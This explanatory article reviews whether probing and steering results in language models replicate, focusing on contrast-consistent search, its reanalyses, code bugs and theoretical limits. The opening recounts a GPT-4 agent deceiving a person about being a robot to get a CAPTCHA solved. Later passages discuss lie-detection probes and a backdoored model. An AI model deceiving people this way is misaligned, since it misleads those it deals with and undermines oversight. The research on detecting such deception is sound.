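# The replication record of probing and steering results in language models

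## What are probing and steering, and what counts as a replication?

Probing and steering are techniques that use the numbers a language model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. Probing reads a property from those numbers, such as whether the sentence in the prompt is true. Steering changes the numbers while the model runs, to change its reply. Since 2022, many papers have reported success with one or the other. Safety researchers are particularly interested because a model's written output may not reflect what it has computed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The lie was exposed by the agent's private notes, which said that it should not reveal it was a robot, but a detector that used the model's internal numbers would not need such notes.

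### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a mid-sized model. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

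h(layer n) = h(layer n−1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update carries information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the models discussed below, it is hundreds or thousands of numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

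Since each layer adds to a running total, an experimenter can save the total at any point, or add a vector to it and let the remaining layers run. The experimenter has to choose a layer and a token, and the choice can affect the result. Marks and Tegmark read LLaMA-2-13B's activations at layer 15, on the full stop that ends each statement. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so that every statement ending in "China" fell in one cluster whether it was true or false. Anyone repeating such an experiment needs to know which token the original used.

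### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation x:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total z = w·x + b into a probability between 0 and 1.

To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements with known labels, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and saves the activations. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, then adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model does not change. The researcher then scores the probe on statements kept out of training. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, as well as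 on entirely different datasets. If true and false statements separate along w, researchers call w a truth direction.

You can get a direction with less computation by averaging the activations of the true statements and subtracting the average for the false ones. This mean-difference direction requires no fitting. Marks and Tegmark prefer it because logistic regression fits w to separate the two groups as well as possible, which tilts w when another feature in the data interferes. The tilted w may sort the statements very well and still be a bad estimate of the direction in which the model stores truth.

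Some of these steps involve random choices, such as which statements go in the test set or what weights a probe starts from. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. A mean-difference direction has no starting weights, so the same data always give the same direction, while other methods can give a different probe for each seed.

### One direction, two uses

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two true statements give (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two false ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the mean-difference direction is (3, 1).

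To probe with this direction, we set w = (3, 1). At the point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 1.5), w·x = 9, so b = −9 makes the probability there one half. A new statement with activation (1, 2) scores 3 + 2 − 9 = −4, so the probe classifies it as false. Steering adds the same direction to the activation.

| Activation | w·x + b | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), unchanged | −4 | 0.02 |
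| (2.5, 2.5), after adding half the direction | 1 | 0.73 |
| (4, 3), after adding the whole direction | 6 | 0.998 |

Adding (3, 1) always raises the score in the last column by 10, but whether the model's answer changes depends on the later layers. If those layers respond only to some third number, steering won't change the answer even though the probe sorts the statements perfectly.

A steering vector, then, is any vector v that an experimenter adds to the activations in the hope of changing behaviour: the new activation is h + αv, where α sets the strength. A trained probe's weights can serve as v. The most cited recipe, though, is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built on mean differences. They start from contrast pairs, two texts that differ only in the answer given. In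 CAA each pair is one multiple-choice question, ending once in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the answer that does not. The vector is the average difference between the two activations at that letter:

v = average over all pairs of [a(question, behaviour answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Keeping the question fixed should cancel out everything except the behaviour. At run time, steering adds the vector v, multiplied by a chosen number, at every token after the user's prompt. A negative multiplier should reduce the behaviour.

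### Keeping score

A probe outputs a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. If 10 of 1,000 replies are lies, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on lies (0%) and on honest replies (100%), so the detector scores 50%, the same as guessing.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If a probe is applied to a new dataset and every score lands above the old threshold, AUROC can still be 1 while balanced accuracy drops to 50%. A team using AUROC could then report a successful replication, while a team using balanced accuracy could report a failure from the same scores.

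For a monitor that sees mostly honest replies, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is more informative than AUROC. This is the share of lies the monitor catches when its threshold flags, say, 1% of honest replies. Suppose every lie scores higher than 95% of the honest replies but lower than the remaining 5%. The detector then has a high AUROC, 0.95, but catches no lies at a false positive rate of 1%.

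Measures of steering are less settled than those of probing. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the answer letter matching the behaviour on 50 held-out questions, and had GPT-4 rate the behaviour in free text from 1 to 10.

### Information present and information used

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, attributes its main problem to a disconnect between the probe and the model. Researchers train the probe on saved activations after the model has been trained for its own task, and this second round of training doesn't test whether the model relies on the information the probe finds. High probe accuracy therefore shows only that the information is present.

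Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, constructed a case in which the property was useless to the model. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help. When they probed one of these networks for tense on ordinary sentences, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a related test on the full training data, replacing these with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

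Another approach is to delete the information and measure how the model's performance changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. A probe could read a word's detailed part of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting that information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of this drop was general damage, since deleting as many random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%. A probe could also tell where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. This doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, because an earlier layer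 may already have used the information, and Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

These are small, old models, but the gap also appears in larger ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that logistic regression and mean difference gave truth probes of very similar accuracy on statements about Spanish words. They then added each method's direction, taken from statements about cities, to the activations of false statements. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13. In the 70B model the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55). A mean-difference direction taken from text with likely and unlikely endings, unrelated to truth, also scored 0.70 in the 13B model, though probes from that text were worse than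 chance on some of the truth datasets. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this direction worked because the true endings in the test statements are also the probable ones. If they are right, a steering effect, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a small number of active features. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to each. Two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer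 on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted, with the 27% coming from a set of 54. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. In runs over five seeds with 23 features, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, which is a real difference but much smaller than the 27% figure suggests. The deletions also did not make the model honest. In one batch, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way.

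The size of the gap seems to depend on the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. The angle was near 0° for output format, as in the two-number example above, but about 83° for hallucination (made-up answers about things that do not exist). *Representation Without Control* (2026) reported a similar failure in a Gemma model. A probe on the activations could detect whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, even on new prompts, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

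Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right time, and it can do that as long as the information is present. But the alarm doesn't prove how the model reaches its decisions.

### Four tests that share a name

Researchers use the word "replication" for several different checks, and attempts to standardise its meaning conflict. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS conference programme, calls work "replicable" if it applies the same analysis to different data, and "robust" if it applies a different analysis, such as rewritten code, to the same data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), which sorted 101 papers on the subject, uses "replicability" for work by a different team with different code, different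 data or both. It defines "adaptability" in one place as the original team running the original code on new data, and in another as a different team doing so.

It is easier to describe each test by what it changes.

| Test | What changes | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Nothing, or only who presses the button | Misreported numbers, lost settings |
| Implementing the method afresh | The code | A bug or an undocumented trick in the original code |
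| Repeating the test on new models or data | The model, the data or both | Luck with one model or one dataset |
| Testing the interpretation | The explanation on trial | A confound, meaning another property that goes together with the target |

Rerunning and reimplementing an experiment are both attempts to get the reported numbers again, which is usually called reproduction. Replication in the narrower sense means testing the claim again with new data, models or researchers.

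Even a rerun can take some work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by executing its code, and one of its criteria is whether the packages, models and data can still be restored and run without version conflicts. It scores generalisation separately, and one of those criteria can be met with a single new example. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) warns that rerunning the same code on the same data will probably give the same results, even if they are wrong because of an error or bias in the code or data.

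The tense experiment shows that a result can replicate without supporting the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose someone had probed a network trained on mixed tenses, found 82.9% and concluded that the network uses tense to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Rerunning the code should give 82.9% again, and a fresh implementation should give roughly the same. The other network designs that Ravichander and colleagues tried scored nearly as high, between 80% and 82%. But a network for which tense was useless gives the same score, so the score doesn't show that the network uses tense. Finding that out took a new experiment, in which "the network uses tense" and "tense is merely there" predict different results.

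### The claims with a record

Four claims have attracted most of the attempts at repetition.

- Contrast-consistent search (CCS): Burns and colleagues reported in 2022 that a probe can learn to pick out correct answers without any labels, from little more than the requirement that its probabilities for the two halves of a contrast pair add up to one.
- Truth directions: Marks and Tegmark reported that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction that carries over to other subjects and sentence forms.
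- Deception probes: several groups have reported that a linear probe can tell from activations when a model is lying or about to misbehave, in one 2024 case with an AUROC above 0.99 on a model with a planted backdoor.
- Steering vectors: Panickssery and colleagues reported that adding a CAA vector raises or lowers behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy in Llama 2 Chat, at little cost to the model's general abilities.

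## Could other researchers reproduce the accuracy of contrast-consistent search?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe for truth without any true/false labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because people may be unable to judge whether a model's answers are right. The method uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to the same question. Since its release in December 2022, other researchers have rerun the code, fixed it and reimplemented the method. They have repeatedly reproduced its high accuracy on easy questions. The evidence is weaker for harder questions, and for the claim that CCS beats simpler methods.

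### How CCS works

In CCS, an experimenter can make a contrast pair from the movie review "I loved this movie" by adding a question about whether its sentiment is positive or negative, then ending one copy with "positive" and the other with "negative." The experimenter runs the model on both copies and saves an activation from each, x⁺ for "positive" and x⁻ for "negative," normally at the last token of the last layer.

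These two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so CCS normalises the two groups separately to remove the effect of the ending. It subtracts the average of the x⁺ activations from each x⁺, and the average of the x⁻ activations from each x⁻. It also rescales each group, but Burns and colleagues found that the subtraction is the step that matters.

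A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that its text is true, p⁺ or p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to lower the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, which would be useless, so the confidence loss decreases as the smaller probability approaches zero.

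| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The row with 0.4 shows the lowest loss a probe can reach if it ignores its input. A constant probability p gives a total loss of p² + (2p − 1)², or 5p² − 4p + 1. The slope, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.2. A probe that has learned something about consistency should therefore get below 0.2.

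Because the result depends on the seed, Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could do without labels. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and chose the first answer if the average was above 0.5.

The losses can't determine which side of the probe's output means "true", because a probe that gives 0.9 to true texts and 0.1 to false ones has the same loss as a probe that does the opposite. Burns and colleagues therefore used the test set's labels to score the predictions both ways round, and reported the higher accuracy. They also described a way to identify the false side without labels, though they didn't use it for the reported accuracies. If statements A and B land on opposite sides, "A and B" must be false, so whichever side it lands on is the false side.

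### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which cover sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and whether one text follows from another. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset except COPA, which had 500 questions about causes and effects. They balanced the questions between the two possible answers, then trained on 60% and tested on the other 40%. They averaged the results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

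They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, where the prediction is the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so a calibrated version of this baseline moves the threshold until half of the predictions go each way. They used the accuracy of logistic regression trained with labels as a ceiling.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
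|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.7 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the four-point advantage comes from T5. Without it, the average gain across the other four models is just under two points, and CCS did worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. GPT-J is the only one of the six models with the left-to-right design of Llama and most later chat models. CCS was only 61.7% accurate on GPT-J, although the supervised probe shows that the model's activations contained much more information than CCS recovered.

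Burns and colleagues put the standard error of these averages at no more than 0.8 points, so a four-point difference is too large to be explained by which questions ended up in the test set. The standard error doesn't include variation from the choice of models or the seed. The 3.2-point spread they report for CCS is across prompt wordings.

Two other results made the paper more interesting than its four-point gain alone. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately. The team also put a list of absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to recover correct answers from the model's activations even when its outputs were wrong, though the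 other models' zero-shot accuracy barely fell. Burns and colleagues also note that a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused UnifiedQA's drop.

### Roger's reanalysis and Burns's reply

Roger (2023) reanalyzed CCS in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, posted on an online forum in March, using a modified version of the original code and ten seeds. The reanalysis tested CCS under good conditions, covering UnifiedQA and GPT-J only on datasets where a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy. CCS passed the basic test, as a single probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as one probe per dataset. Burns replied under the post, agreeing with most of the results but not all of the conclusions.

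Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. No probe can score below 50%, because the label flip turns an accuracy of 25% into 75%. But the flip adds little if a probe is only guessing. On 400 test questions, pure guesses land about two points away from 50% on average, so flipping would raise their average accuracy to about 52%.

An accuracy of 75% requires the activations of true and false texts to be so far apart that many random directions separate them to some degree. Some of those directions point toward "true" and others toward "false". Without the flip, their accuracies would average about 50%, but with it they all count as successes.

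Burns accepted that future work should use random probes as the baseline, but considered the improvement from 75% to 95% large because it cuts the number of errors by a factor of five. Burns also doubted that random probes would reach 75% on most models and datasets. *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a later Stanford student project by Tao, McCann and Calero Forero, found a similar baseline on another model, DeBERTa. Untrained probes averaged 76.8% on IMDB movie reviews, where CCS scored 86.1%. IMDB is one of the easy datasets, so this result doesn't settle whether random probes would do as well on the others.

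Roger next tested whether CCS finds the only accurate direction. Over 20 rounds, Roger trained a series of probes, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the series. On UnifiedQA, removing the original CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that models have many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

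Burns had never claimed that the direction was unique, and suspected that the 20 probes sort texts into true and false in roughly the same way. Roger gave an example in the comments of how this could happen. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate classifies the texts perfectly by itself, and the coordinate directions are all at right angles, but they carry the same information. So Roger's 20 probes are good evidence that CCS doesn't find a unique direction, but weak evidence for 20 different features.

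Roger also removed the mean-difference direction, after which both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. That doesn't follow either, because one reader saw the same drop after removing the mean difference from artificial data in which two independent dimensions each predicted the label.

Where CCS was accurate, different random seeds gave roughly the same direction. This held for UnifiedQA and for GPT-J on IMDB. Roger measured the agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and noted that even 0.4 is high for vectors this long. Two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

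**Test loss.** The first figure in the paper is a histogram of the probe's answers on COPA training questions, which Roger learned by asking the team. The paper didn't specify this, so readers could think CCS finds probes with a low loss on new questions. Burns acknowledged that the team had forgotten to specify it and said they had already corrected the conference version. Roger found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than outputting 0.4 for every input.

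A probe can be accurate even when it is inconsistent. If p⁺ is 0.99 and p⁻ is 0.9, the probe treats both answers as true, and the loss is 1.60. The combined score is (0.99 + 0.1)/2 = 0.545, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is the first answer, which may well be right. Roger often saw inconsistent probes that were usually more confident in the right answer.

Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss. Burns also thought the distinction between training and test data less important here, since a method without labels can always train on the questions it has to answer. This seems a fair defence of the accuracy claim, as the published accuracies came from held-out questions anyway. It's a less convincing defence of the explanation, because a CCS direction was called "truth-like" for satisfying the logic of truth, and it sometimes fails to do so on new questions.

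In the original experiments, the text always ends with the answer. Roger tried adding text after it. This made no difference on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, adding a full stop was harmless, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate, while supervised probes on the same activations were unaffected. CCS did better with activations from eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a GPT-style model mostly keeps information used to predict the next token, which may have little to do with whether the preceding statement was true.

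### Bugs in the released code

Roger warned that both public versions of the original code had "major bugs". *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists the bugs in the GitHub repository separately from those in the zip file, which contains the code that Burns and colleagues ran for the paper.

The repository's linear probe had no sigmoid, so its outputs weren't probabilities and the two losses were no longer meaningful. A line in its training loop was also indented incorrectly, which in Python changes what the loop repeats. Anyone who downloaded the repository and got poor results could have blamed the method rather than the code. The list doesn't report either error for the zip file, so these errors alone don't cast doubt on the published table.

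The zip file wrongly added a space and an end-of-text marker to GPT-J's inputs, which may matter more for the published numbers. Because GPT-J is so sensitive to its last tokens, this error could partly explain its weak score, but the list doesn't include its accuracy with and without the fix.

According to the list, the code also normalised the activations before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test questions influenced the averages, and it rescaled them differently from how the paper described. A new implementation that followed the paper exactly would therefore have used a slightly different method from the original code.

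### How much does the CCS loss contribute?

In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) argued that nearly all of the method's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, although most discussion of CCS focused on logical consistency. The evidence was already in the original paper, where Burns and colleagues had also taken the difference x⁺ − x⁻ for each pair and found the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. This standard technique scored 69.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, scored 69.8%.

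Emmons describes these as 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. Guessing gets 50%, so comparing gains over guessing is more informative, and by that measure they are 91% and 93% of CCS's gain. The gap may be even smaller, because an appendix to the original paper gives 70.1% for the principal component in what it describes as the same setting.

This is less of a coincidence than it looks. Let a and b be the scores that a direction gives to the two halves of a pair. After the separate normalisation both average zero, and the variance of their difference is

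Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, much like the confidence loss. The last term is large when a and b have opposite signs, much like the consistency loss. Maximising the variance therefore asks for nearly the same thing as CCS. Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose, and suggests that the remaining gap might come from the constant b in the CCS probe, which the principal-component method lacks.

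*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2023) presented another loss function for contrast pairs. With one setting it produced a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS, and with a better setting it reached a higher test accuracy than CCS, though this result is tentative.

The most thorough test of the two losses is Schouten and Bloem's *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (November 2025). They trained CCS probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, using nine datasets and 30 seeds. They then tested each loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which gives the method its name, therefore contributes less than the confidence loss, which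 Burns and colleagues added to rule out a useless solution.

According to Schouten and Bloem, a direction along which activations hardly vary is trivially consistent. Every text gets a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each contrast pair add up to about one even if the direction doesn't track truth. The confidence loss steers the probe toward high-variance directions instead, and in a dataset of contrast pairs, one of these is often the direction that separates true from false.

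They concluded that a probe should be consistent relative to how much the activations vary, and that this goal has an exact solution. The simplest version looks for the direction, of length one, that makes the average product E[ab] as negative as possible. The product is very negative when the two halves of a pair land far from zero on opposite sides. If the rows of the matrices X⁺ and X⁻ are the centred activations, the answer is an eigenvector of

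X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or reverses without turning, and standard software computes it directly. There are no starting weights, so the seed no longer matters. This method keeps the −2E[ab] term of the formula above and drops the other two.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The three CCS columns are the lowest, median and highest of the 30 seeds.

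| Dataset and token | CCS lowest | CCS median | CCS highest | Principal component | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
| IMDB, answer | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 |

On the easy datasets, accuracy varies by only a point or two across seeds, and the eigenvector matches it. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS can score 90% or no better than guessing, depending on the seed. The original procedure kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which may hide some of this variation.

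The result for cities at the full stop is a problem for Emmons's argument. The first principal component's accuracy falls to 51% there, and it does almost as badly on two other datasets, while CCS stays above 90%. The accurate direction is still among the principal components of the differences, but it is the second or fourth rather than the first. Contrast pairs make truth easy to find when the probe reads the answer token, but the choice of method matters again when it reads the full stop a few characters later.

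Schouten and Bloem also use the eigenvalues, which measure how strongly each direction separates the pairs. One large eigenvalue suggests that the pairs differ in a single property. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction tracked whether the answer described a pleasant or an unpleasant event, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than CCS with its best random seed. So when CCS fails on a dataset, the model may still contain information about the correct answer, but the pairs may also differ in another property that is easier to find. Farquhar and colleagues published proofs and experiments concerning the same weakness in 2023.

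### Which parts of the accuracy claim reproduced?

**Other researchers reproduced the high accuracy on easy questions.** Roger and two student teams did so with modified versions of the original code. Tao and colleagues also tested one-star and five-star Yelp reviews, which the original paper hadn't used, and got 97.8%, compared with 98% for a supervised probe. They got about 71% on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. Schouten and Bloem also found high accuracy in Llama-2-7b for cities, translations and reviews.

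**CCS's advantage over a model's own answers has had less testing.** In another Stanford student project, *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, Byun and Baker corrected inconsistencies in the code's data processing and ran it on RoBERTa. CCS scored 87.5% on IMDB, compared with 83.5% for the model's zero-shot answers, and 88.9% on Amazon reviews, compared with 79.4%. This is encouraging because RoBERTa and T0 were the two models on which CCS scored below calibrated zero-shot in the original table.

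However, Byun and Baker tested only two sentiment datasets and did not calibrate the zero-shot answers. In the original experiments, calibration alone raised zero-shot accuracy by more than four points. Roger; Tao and colleagues; and Schouten and Bloem compared CCS with supervised or random probes rather than with zero-shot answers. The evidence that CCS averages 71.2%, against 67.2% for zero-shot answers, therefore still comes mainly from the original run.

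**The weak result on GPT-J also reproduced, but it isn't a general limit of left-to-right models.** In a workshop paper, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) investigated why CCS does badly on these models and improved its performance, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. On Llama-2-7b, which has the same left-to-right design as GPT-J, CCS reaches 87% on IMDB and 93% on Amazon reviews. For this result, Schouten and Bloem read a middle layer, as Roger had recommended, but Llama 2 is also a better model, so the choice of layer may not explain all of the improvement.

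**The results "without supervision" used some label information.** The label flip takes one bit of information from the test labels. More importantly, Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that each answer was correct half of the time, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) showed that CCS can fail when the training set isn't balanced.

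Normalising the "Yes" and "No" texts separately is one likely reason. If 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", the average activation of the "Yes" texts is shifted toward "true", and subtracting it removes part of the signal. Suppose truth contributes +1 to an activation and falsehood −1. Within each group, this creates a variance of 1 for a balanced dataset but only 0.36 for a 90/10 split, so other properties of the text account for a larger share of the total variance.

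*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a later software package that deals with some of the practical problems. It includes clean versions of the original method and an improved one. The improved version trains faster and resolves the flip with Platt scaling, which fits a small correction to the probe's scores but normally needs some labelled examples. Instead of CCS, the package defaults to a method that builds on the principal component and, like Schouten and Bloem's, solves for the direction exactly.

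Later studies did not reliably reproduce the accuracy of CCS on harder questions. On COPA and RTE, two of the original ten datasets, the median seed in Llama-2-7b scored between 47% and 57%, depending on the token. *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, by another Stanford student team (Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer), extended CCS to questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. With GPT-2, CCS averaged 23.3% over four datasets. A supervised probe averaged only 26.8%, so the failure may be due more to the model than to CCS.

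Accuracy can be unstable, as in their best configuration, where keeping the best of 10 training runs gave 35.6%, the best of 15 gave 26.4% and the best of 25 gave 36.2%. The abstract reports a top accuracy of 43.6%, but no CCS result in their tables is that high. That figure appears several times in the tables as the supervised probe's score.

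## Does contrast-consistent search find what a model knows?

Researchers were interested in CCS mainly because Burns and colleagues proposed it as a way to find out what a model knows even when its output is wrong. High accuracy on movie reviews doesn't show that a probe does this, because it may be detecting something else that correlates with the right answers in those reviews. Later tests suggest that CCS tends to find the most prominent yes-or-no difference in the activations. For ordinary movie reviews, that difference usually matches the right answer, but adding one irrelevant word to each review can change that.

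### The argument from consistency

The original argument was that truth is consistent under negation and that few other features in a language model are likely to be. The topic of a text, for example, is the same in both halves of a contrast pair. So if a probe confidently puts the two halves on opposite sides, it has probably found truth.

This only works if there are few other such features. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth, then tested what CCS finds in practice.

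Their first theorem takes any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The rule could be "the answer is yes", but it could also be "the question has an even number of letters". Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² = (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. Both losses are squares and can't go below zero, so no probe can get a lower loss. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h, so the probe answers every question according to the rule, whatever the rule is.

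Four movie reviews each have "Banana" or "Shed" added at the end. One probe classifies the reviews by sentiment, and the other outputs h = 1 for "Shed" and h = 0 for "Banana".

| Review | Added word | Sentiment probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Word probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved it" | Banana | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| "Great acting" | Shed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| "I fell asleep" | Banana | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
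| "A waste of money" | Shed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The word probe gets the sentiment right for two reviews out of four, the same as guessing, but its loss is as low as the sentiment probe's. All 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to four questions have a loss of zero.

The second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any yes-or-no labelling of the questions, there is another probe that has the same loss and agrees with the labelling everywhere. Its outputs are 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees with the labelling, and the original p⁺ and p⁻ elsewhere. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it depends only on how close the smaller output is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a corrected version that treats outputs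 near 1 the same way as outputs near 0.

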